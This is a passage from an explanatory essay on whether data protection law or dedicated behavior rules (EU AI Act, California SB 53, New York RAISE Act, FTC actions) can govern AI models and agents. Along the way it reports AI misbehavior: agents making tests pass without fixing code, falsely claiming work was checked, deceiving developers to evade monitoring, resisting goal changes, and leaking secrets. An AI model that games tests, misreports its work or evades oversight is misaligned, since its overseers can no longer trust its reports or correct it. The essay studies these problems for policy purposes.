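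The right they propose would cover "high-risk" inferences, including those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person an inference is about could then challenge it if she thought it unreasonable. Companies could still experiment on a small scale, which they would need to do to gather this evidence.

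The firm that openly trained its depression detector for hiring would have trouble here. Even if the detector were perfectly accurate, the firm would have to explain why the sound of someone's voice is a fair basis for inferring a medical condition, and why depression should count against an applicant for, say, an accounting job.

Wachter and Mittelstadt ask for more than the explanations that the *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgments have since required. Under their proposal, a company that used a customer's address to calculate her credit score would have to justify using it, and telling her that a different address would have improved her score would not be enough.

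They also want protection to depend less on whether the data is personal. One of their examples is a shopping cart that suggests products based on its contents and how fast it is pushed, which influences the shopper without anyone knowing who she is. But the right still covers only conclusions about people. The advice to mix bleach with ammonia is a conclusion about cleaning floors, so the proposal would not require anyone to justify it.

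### From data protection to human rights

Mantelero (2022) moves furthest from data in *Beyond Data*, arguing that AI now affects a broader range of fundamental rights than privacy, so an assessment that covers only personal data will miss many of its effects. He would replace it with an assessment that covers a system's effects on human rights and the social and ethical values of the place where people will use it. In his method, experts help steer the design of a product or service, so the assessment is meant to change the product as well as document it.

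The hardware store's kiosk chatbot needs no DPIA, but a human rights assessment would still apply because customers can be hurt. The assessors would consider how likely dangerous advice is and how badly it could injure someone. They might tell the store to block questions about mixing chemicals. If they also looked at local conditions, they might notice that many customers read the answers in a second language and could miss a warning.

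Mantelero's proposal is the most useful of these against bad behavior that involves no information about anyone. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment applies a similar idea to some high-risk systems. But the assessment can help only if someone anticipates the danger or finds it by testing.

### Contextual integrity

In work from 2004 and 2009, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes each flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (the "transmission principle"). When a family doctor tells a psychiatrist in confidence about a patient's depression, all five fit the norms of medicine. If the doctor tells the patient's employer instead,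 the change of recipient is enough to make the flow wrong. Secrecy is not the goal of the theory, so an assistant that hid a patient's allergy from her surgeon would not be an example of good privacy.

The theory suits language models well because they can pass on information in ways nobody specifically planned. An agent that lets an employee's chemotherapy appointment influence a list of promotion candidates has moved medical information into a setting where it does not belong, even if nobody has sold or repurposed the model.

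Researchers have turned the theory into tests. One benchmark, CI-Bench, uses 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails from eight areas of life. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports that models tested on it judged much better whether sharing was appropriate when the relevant norm was stated explicitly. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to govern models with written norms, but models that judge well may still act badly. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarizes another test, PrivacyLens, in which models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it, and leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions. PrivacyLens dates from 2024, so the exact figure probably does not describe current models.

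Models still disclose information inappropriately in more recent tests. *Capable but Careless* (2026) examined agents that operate ordinary computer applications, on tasks that required sharing some information and withholding the rest. The agents leaked information by including more than the task required. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had two language models talk to each other, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. The first model shared the information with people who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

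Some developers build the privacy theory into the agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that first writes a short card listing the people involved, the types of data and the purpose, and then decides field by field what to share. This made it leak less, and it still completed its forms.

The hard part is knowing the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal" in practice, partly because laws do not always match people's moral expectations and surveys of users may capture only individual preferences. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that people often disagree about what violates privacy. Agents make this harder because a single request, such as "sort out my move", might take one agent through a bank, a school and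 a doctor's office, each with its own norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that scholars disagree about whether to revise the theory, supplement it or replace it.

Contextual integrity also does not replace purpose limitation for models. The legal scholar Isabel Hahn has suggested using it to enforce the GDPR's purpose limitation rule more strictly against powerful companies. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that an anonymous model is not information about any particular person, so there is no data subject whose expectations its sale could violate. They are concerned about applicants whom someone may later assess with the model.

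### Misbehavior within an approved purpose

The main objection to these proposals is that they mostly regulate what people do with models and where information goes, so a model can misbehave while everyone follows the rules. Suppose a company registers an agent for writing software and uses it only for that. When asked to fix a program, the agent makes the tests pass without fixing it. The agent is still being used for its registered purpose, it has inferred nothing about anyone, and no private information has moved. Mantelero's assessors could consider the danger, but probably only if they expected the faulty program to harm someone.

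The objection is weaker against some proposals than others. If the hospital's depression detector works badly for patients with strong accents, purpose limitation does not help, because diagnosing patients is what the detector is for. Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand for reliable methods would apply, at least where the result affects an important decision. Contextual integrity covers an agent that discloses too much during a task its owner approved. Both ideas can cover misbehavior within an approved purpose, but only when it concerns information about people.

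Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier could fairly reply that they are addressing a different problem: they want to limit the power that companies gain by owning models they can apply to anyone. A depression detector that did exactly what a recruitment firm wanted would still give the firm that power. Their scheme might also help indirectly with the risks of model behavior, since an authority would learn from registration which risky models exist, and independent researchers could use hosted access to examine a model for wider dangers.

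A defender could add that a narrow purpose leaves less room for misbehavior. This is true if the system itself is narrow, since a detector that can only produce a score cannot delete a payroll folder. It is much less true of a general-purpose agent, which keeps all its other abilities even if the developer enters its purpose in a register as "writing software". The developer could make the entry stricter, for example "writing software without tampering with the tests". But then the purpose includes a rule about behavior, and the developer can only find out whether the agent follows it by testing the agent.

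## The view that model behavior needs rules of its own

The third view is that a law about information is the wrong place to start, because it covers bad behavior only when that involves information about someone. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It once proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with this experiment and a later one at the *Wall Street Journal*, where an improved version lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

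None of these mistakes was a misuse of personal data.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026) attack the GDPR more directly in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, which the IAPP published in September. They argue that the GDPR depends on a controller who decides in advance what data to collect, what to use it for and when to delete it. But a company that uses an agent may set only a broad goal, and the agent works out the steps as it goes. Since nobody can predict those steps, the three lawyers conclude that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete".

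National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (August 2026) makes this argument partly with the example of an agent told to "map regional market sentiment" from the web. An older program would have collected only the fields its programmer listed, but the agent picks its own sites and might end up in a forum where people discuss their debts under their own names. If the company writes a privacy notice beforehand, it will partly be guessing what data the agent will collect.

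In the second example, an agent reads data from a fitness tracker. It begins by counting steps and later infers that the user is close to burnout. Making that inference may count as a new purpose, which would call for the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, but the agent cannot pause mid-task to carry out the test.

The argument is more convincing about consent than about purpose limitation. People can't give informed consent to a use that nobody has thought of. But the GDPR requires a company to state the purpose of the processing, which the company can often do without listing every action, just as it can describe an employee's job without listing every phone call. The company also chooses the agent's tools, and an agent that can read only step counts can infer much less. Some agents can also pause for a small check, as the form-filling assistant does when it lists the people,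 data and purpose before sharing anything.

Defenders of the GDPR reply that a controller can declare a broad purpose at the start. This would satisfy the rule, but a purpose broad enough to cover whatever the agent decides to do doesn't restrict the agent much.

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen suggest remedies that are less radical than their diagnosis. They want people to be more than passive "data subjects", companies to replace fixed policies with controls that work while the agent runs, and data to stay on the user's own device where feasible. These are all reforms of data protection. They might well stop an agent from spreading someone's health data, but an agent running entirely on an office laptop can still delete the payroll folder.

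The law professor Ana Beduschi is less pessimistic about existing law. According to the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she sees agents as sophisticated tools of whoever deploys them and thinks the GDPR is still the right baseline for protecting personal data. But she thinks it must work alongside wider rules on governance, accountability and fundamental rights.

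### Fixed datasets and stable purposes

Gardhouse and colleagues examine Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training and testing data properly. Developers must keep track of where the data came from and, if it is personal, why it was originally collected. Article 10 assumes that the dataset is fixed before anyone uses the system, that collection happens at identifiable moments, and that the data has a stable purpose.

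A bank's credit-scoring model fits these assumptions. The bank gathers its records of past loans, trains the model on them, and uses it to predict who will repay. A personal assistant agent fits none of those assumptions. It reads new email every morning, so the data that shapes its behavior keeps growing after release. It looks things up whenever a task requires it, so there is no single moment when data is collected. And it may use one message from a school for several purposes, such as filling in a calendar, booking a flight, and drafting a letter to an employer.

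Some standard safeguards work less well for agents. Before training a model, a developer can replace names with codes or exact ages with age ranges, but an agent may use new information before anyone has had a chance to do this. Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) have a similar problem, because they assume a fairly stable set of operations that someone can assess in advance. The GDPR requires controllers to review DPIAs when the risk changes, but this helps only if they keep revising the assessment after launch.

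The criticism targets Article 10 and DPIAs, and Gardhouse and colleagues still leave the protection of personal data mainly to the GDPR. It applies more to some agents than to others. An agent that starts every task with an empty memory and the same three tools is fairly similar to the bank's model. Following the Spanish authority's advice to separate and delete agents' memories would make other agents more like that model too.

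Better data protection rules would still leave a gap. In 2025 a startup's agent revealed confidential information about a possible company acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss this as a privacy failure, but a business secret need not be personal data, so those rules might not cover the leak.

### The AI Act's duties for powerful models

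The AI Act's rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" are the most developed example of this approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Personal data plays no part in this test, so a developer that removed all of it from its training set would have the same duties.

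*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office; and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

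A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused to sign. A developer that follows the code benefits from a presumption that it complies with the act, and one that does not must show that it complies in some other way. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that developers must always assess:

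- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model strategically distorts the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

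Only manipulation has much to do with personal data, because its definition includes personalized targeting. But a model could mislead a million people with the same message without using any data about them.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists model tendencies that might cause them. These include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, "lawlessness", collusion with other AI systems and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. The model that falsely claims to have checked a spreadsheet shows one of these tendencies, although a single false claim falls far short of a systemic risk. The code also mentions privacy and the protection of personal data, but only as one example among many, alongside the environment and democratic processes.

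For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it set earlier. If the risk is too high, the developer has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The tests should reflect how people will use the model, including with tools. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a developer could have an agent handle customer requests over a long period and watch whether it starts taking unintended actions as conditions change. The GDPR does not explicitly require running a model and observing it in this way.

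### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

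The California statute defines some of these incidents by what the model did. One is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it counts even if nobody is hurt and no personal data is involved. A false claim about a spreadsheet would not meet this standard, because the statute limits "catastrophe" to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

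Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in both SB 53 and the EU's code, so the two overlap on at least one serious alignment failure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

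Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its rules for large frontier developers are similar, but it goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

Whether these laws apply to a company depends on how much computing it used or how much money it makes, not on whether personal data is involved or a model behaves badly. Behavior matters only once the duties apply. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a state law aimed at large developers can miss a highly capable agent from a small developer. The GDPR, by contrast, applies even to a pizza shop with a customer list. But if a five-person startup sold an agent that could empty its customers' bank accounts, the state laws would at most apply to the developer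 of the underlying model.

### Agents that fall between the rules

The AI Act covers more companies than the state laws, but its main requirements for finished products apply only to systems with a "high-risk" intended use, such as recruitment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens to an agent outside this category.

Suppose the hardware store turns the chatbot in its app into an agent that plans household repairs and orders the materials. A customer asks for help with a stained floor. The agent orders bleach and an ammonia cleaner, then tells him to mix them. The agent is not high-risk, so the AI Act mainly requires that the customer be told he is dealing with an AI. The EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover software sold without a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act covers such software, but it deals with cybersecurity,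 and this agent gave its dangerous instructions without being hacked.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law that applies before harm occurs requires such an agent to avoid hurting people in normal use. The duties for powerful models don't clearly cover this harm, since one dangerous cleaning tip is hardly a systemic risk. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, but it compensates people after they are injured. The bleach example is therefore largely outside today's behavior rules too.

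High-risk agents are subject to more rules, but Gardhouse and colleagues think many of these rules fit badly. Much like the data rules they criticize, the AI Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries at launch, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. For example, the act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but an agent that allocates scarce housing aid has no single correct answer to give. The act also requires a stop button that brings the system to a safe halt, but stopping an agent does little good once it has made irreversible payments.

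Responsibility is also uneven. The provider must design a high-risk agent so that people can oversee it. The company that uses the agent decides which tools and permissions it gets, but has no clear duty to put all of the oversight measures in place.

Nannini and colleagues add that an agent's behavior can drift, changing gradually as it builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. EU product law was written for distinct changes, such as a software update, so it is hard to determine under that law when a slow change has produced a new product that needs a new assessment. In their view, companies cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if they cannot trace this drift.

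That would be a strict rule, but it will have little force for some time. The same 2026 amendments that banned nudification tools postponed the high-risk requirements, most of which had been due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Delays in writing the technical standards were a key reason for the postponement.

The Commission has made some progress in clarifying which systems count as high-risk. Under draft guidelines it published in May 2026, a provider cannot avoid the label merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This would partly block the tactic that Bertuzzi described in 2025.

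Supporters of behavior rules can reply that lawmakers could fix most of these faults without changing the basic approach. Lawmakers could cover the repair agent by requiring anyone who offers an agent to the public to test it for foreseeable dangers. They wouldn't first have to decide whose personal data was involved. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves want future rules to pay more attention to an agent's tools, permissions and interfaces, and to draw on contract, tort and financial law.

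### Self-assessment and the FTC

People often complain that data protection law produces paperwork, and the same complaint could be made about the new rules. The state laws mostly require companies to publish frameworks and report incidents. Under the EU's code, developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers have to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only under limited conditions. The AI Act generally doesn't require a regulator to approve a system before a company sells it. These arrangements are much like a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which a company also writes about itself.

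The code improves on the DPIA in some ways. Developers must set their risk limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a launch. They must also test the model, whereas a company could fill in a DPIA without running the system.

But someone has to check the results, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Office has enough people to do it. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff across six units, while the experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the office earn between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers research engineers and similar staff between $200,000 and $340,000. Illinois will partly avoid this problem by using independent auditors, starting in 2028.

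American consumer protection law can also provide an outside check. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, whether or not they involve personal data. If a company advertises that its shopping agent always asks before spending money, and the agent buys a sofa without asking, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive.

The agency is now examining AI developers under this power. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people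 at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not show that either company broke the law. But Anthropic said the investigation could change how its models are designed.

The FTC has long used the same power against companies that break their privacy promises, so in the United States one broad rule can cover both privacy and model behavior. But a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The harm to the customer who breathes in toxic gas in his bathroom might well meet this test, but a model's deception of its developer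 in a laboratory probably would not, because no consumer has yet been exposed to the model.

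## Whether a model holds personal data, and what correction and erasure can change

The GDPR lets people have false information about them corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, have information about them erased (Article 17). If a pizza shop has the wrong address for a customer, it finds her entry and changes it. A language model has no such entries, because training turns text into billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and nobody can identify the ones that concern a particular person.

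The three views differ first on whether those numbers are personal data. If they are, anyone who stores a copy of the model is processing personal data and has duties to the people the data describes. If they aren't, the law covers the training data and the model's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself.

### The Hamburg thesis

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models store no personal data. A model splits text into short fragments called tokens, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", some of which also appear in unrelated words. According to the paper, a trained model stores only how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. After "Mü", for example, "ller" is more likely than "he", which would form *Mühe*, German for "effort". The authority regards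 this likelihood as a fact about language, not about Mia Müller.

In its legal argument, the paper compares tokens with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Those point to a particular person or something that person owns, but a fragment like "ller" does not. The paper accepts that researchers have made some models reproduce their training text, but gives reasons to doubt that this matters. Under the court's case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. An extraction attack needs expertise, money and access to the training data, and may be illegal in Germany.

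On this view, a company has no data protection duties for storing a model on its server, and it can use the model even if the developer trained it unlawfully. People can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they can't make any demands about the model itself. The GDPR's accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model either.

The token argument would also imply that a printed list of patients is not personal data, since the list consists of letters that appear in other words. The list is personal data because the letters stand in a particular order. A better test is whether someone can get the information back out. The Hamburg paper advises companies to install filters against extraction, which is somewhat inconsistent with the view that the model contains no personal data to extract.

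### The European board's test

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board rejected the general thesis. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested, says that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even if only software can read it. Authorities must therefore decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person in that data:

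- Someone extracts her personal data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

An authority deciding whether a model holds personal data has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract it, and how much time and money those means would take. A model that anyone can download faces many more possible attackers than one that only a company's employees can use. The developer can support a claim that the model holds no personal data with evidence, such as how it filtered the training data and how the model withstood known attacks. But each test shows only that the model resists the attack tested. Some models, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be considered free of personal data.

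VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a position between the two. It argues that the prompt is what identifies a person, so whether a model holds personal data depends on which prompts people are reasonably likely to use in each application. That is sensible for a company choosing a model for one narrow task, but it helps little with a public chatbot whose users may type anything. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, points out in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that if the Hamburg thesis is rejected, anyone who wants to use a model from which people could extract personal data must first check whether the developer trained it lawfully, which takes considerable effort.

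Experiments mostly support the board. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually began to output training text instead, sometimes including people's email addresses and phone numbers. With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages. The HmbBfDI answered that the $200 did not include the researchers' time and expertise, or the nine terabytes of text they needed to check the results.

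*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found much longer passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% without a bypass. These results are a poor guide to how much a model retains about someone who appears on two web pages, because the web contains many copies and quotations of a bestseller. But the board's test covers every person in the training data. Any leading chatbot can tell a user where a serving prime minister went to school, so it is hard to see how its model could count as anonymous.

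The opinion doesn't analyze sensitive data, automated decisions, data protection by design, data protection impact assessments or the compatibility of purposes, though it notes that all of these may still matter for AI models. Several of them are the parts of the GDPR most likely to affect what a model does.

The board does address behavior in its discussion of legitimate interests. It says that authorities checking whether a developer can rely on this legal basis may consider whether the developer has taken measures against misuse, such as deepfakes, phishing and manipulative agents. An authority could therefore ask about a model's behavior without first deciding what its weights contain. But passing this test would show only that the developer may process personal data.

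The board and the Hamburg authority agree on one situation, in which a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous. Both hold that if nobody processes personal data when using the model, the GDPR does not apply to that use and the earlier breach does not make it unlawful.

### The attempt to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing what counts as personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Information would no longer have been personal data for one organization merely because another could identify the person. According to the Commission's explanation, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. The Hamburg authority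 had argued much the same about extraction attacks. Under the proposal, a bank running a downloaded model could have claimed that the weights were not personal data in its hands, even if the developer could have identified people from them because it had the training data for comparison.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the proposed new definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). A leaked draft from the member states dropped it later that month, IAPP reported. The member states' formal position, announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), also keeps the existing definition. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position adds standards for pseudonymized data, such as records with codes in place of names.

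The European Parliament saw a first draft of its report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), but had not agreed on a position by late October. Negotiations between the institutions can't start until it does. On November 19, a coalition of campaigners appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, 2026, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*). The definition stands for now, and will probably survive because the governments oppose the change.

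### Why the weights say little about behavior

Suppose a model has memorized a nurse's home address, and its developer trains one copy to refuse questions about where private people live and another to answer anything. A stalker who asks for the address will get it only from the second copy. But both copies still have the address in their weights, so the board's test gives the same result for both, at least if anyone can download them.

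The experiment with books has the same ambiguity. GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4% of the Harry Potter book before refusing to continue. It may have memorized less than the other models, or it may just have been quicker to refuse.

A system can also learn to mislead without any data about people. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, a program that learned by playing against copies of itself and used no records of human games. It learned to bluff because bluffing won money. Bluffing is legitimate in poker, but a coding agent could similarly learn to fake its test results if training rewarded it for doing so. Removing every name from the training data would not change that incentive.

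### The murderer who never was

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about people, a problem for which the right to correction would seem most useful. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also have blocked all other information about him.

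The second, in March 2025, was far more serious. A Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, which made the story more believable. An American lawyer told the magazine that Holmen might struggle to sue for defamation, partly because ChatGPT had told the story only to him. Data protection law is more useful here because its accuracy principle doesn't require anyone else to have read the statement.

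noyb (2025) filed its complaint with the Norwegian authority and named OpenAI's American company. It argued that the company's Dublin office was probably a formality, meant to bring OpenAI under an Irish regulator that noyb considers inactive. By June 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority anyway. About twenty months after the filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending.

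In a reply quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since made the chatbot more accurate. The murder story stopped appearing after the update, but Holmen and noyb still fear that the model has retained false information about him.

ChatGPT may never have stored the story about Holmen. More likely, it combined a few facts about him with the kind of crime that often appears in the news. In that case there is no false record to erase. Correcting the answer doesn't help much, because the model writes a new one each time someone asks. This is a problem for the Hamburg authority's solution, which gives people rights over a chatbot's output but none over the model that produces it.

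As remedies, noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it stops producing inaccurate results. If the authority grants the second request, it will have used the accuracy principle to change the model's behavior, which a right designed for databases seems unable to do.

### Why blocking a name is not enough

Blocking the name is a cheaper way for a company to respond to such a complaint. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One belonged to an Australian mayor whom it had falsely linked to a bribery scandal. Another was "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake.

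A filter like this protects the person who complained, but it also suppresses true statements about him and about anyone with the same name. It doesn't protect other people about whom the model has little information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why such errors will recur, using birthdays as its example. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training often fails to fix this, because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess sometimes earns credit by being right.

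The paper proposes changing the scoring so that a model loses more for a confident mistake than for admitting that it doesn't know. That could help both Holmen and the public figure with the wrong date of birth, as well as a user who asks which screws fit a particular shelf. But nobody can demand this change through a request to correct their own data.

Adding web search probably helped people in Holmen's position more than any list of blocked names, because ChatGPT could look them up instead of guessing. OpenAI could add search without finding or erasing anything in the weights.

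### Machine unlearning

Sometimes a model has memorized personal data, such as a phone number, and the person wants it removed. The surest method is to retrain the model without her data, but doing so for every request would cost far too much. Machine unlearning is a family of cheaper methods that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The EDPB lists unlearning among the measures developers could consider when people report that a model has memorized their data. It also mentions later training that would "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data, though such attempts may fail.

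*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that people tend to confuse: removing information from a model and stopping the model from producing it. Suppose a chef asks a developer to remove her home address from its model, and the developer retrains the model without the page that contained it. The weights may still encode that she lives above her restaurant and where the restaurant is, so the model could infer her address. An output filter can hide the address but leaves it in the weights. Even after perfect removal, a user could paste the address into a prompt and ask for directions.

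Tests suggest that many unlearning methods hide information more than they remove it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models "forget" a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, which should not have happened if those facts had been removed.

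Forgotten knowledge can return even when nobody tries to retrieve it. Developers often store a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, and this rose to 83% at lower precision.

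Hiding the phone number may be good enough for the woman it belongs to, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer keeps checking. This is much less useful once people can download the model and retrain it. For such models, leaving material out of the training data is safer, but it doesn't help anyone whose details are already in the weights.

Unlearning also needs a specific target, such as a phone number or the text of a book. A model's tendency to accuse people of invented crimes when it has little information about them didn't come from any particular page of its training data. If OpenAI had removed everything about Holmen from the model, the model would have had even less information about him and might have invented more.

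### Orders to delete the whole model

American regulators have sometimes gone further and made companies destroy their models, so that the companies don't keep the benefit of data they should never have had. In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed from users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' consent.

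Deleting a model also ends all of its bad behavior, so it is the most powerful remedy here. But in these two cases, the reason for deletion was how the company had obtained or kept the data. Everalbum could have trained a new model on photos it was allowed to use, and that model could have made the same mistakes. Deleting a model that millions of people relied on would also be a drastic response to a complaint about one person's data.

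The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was based on how the company's face recognition system behaved. The system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff followed them around the store, searched them or told them to leave. The FTC said Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this, such as testing the system's accuracy. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban mattered more than the deletion because Rite Aid had bought its technology from outside companies, and could otherwise have deleted everything and bought another system that made the same mistakes.

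## Whether people can consent to a model's behavior

Correction, erasure and deletion come after something has gone wrong, while consent is supposed to let people decide beforehand which risks to accept. A person who consents under the GDPR agrees only to a use of her data. But a company might hope that her consent also covers what its model does, much as a patient who signs a form before surgery accepts the risk of infection.

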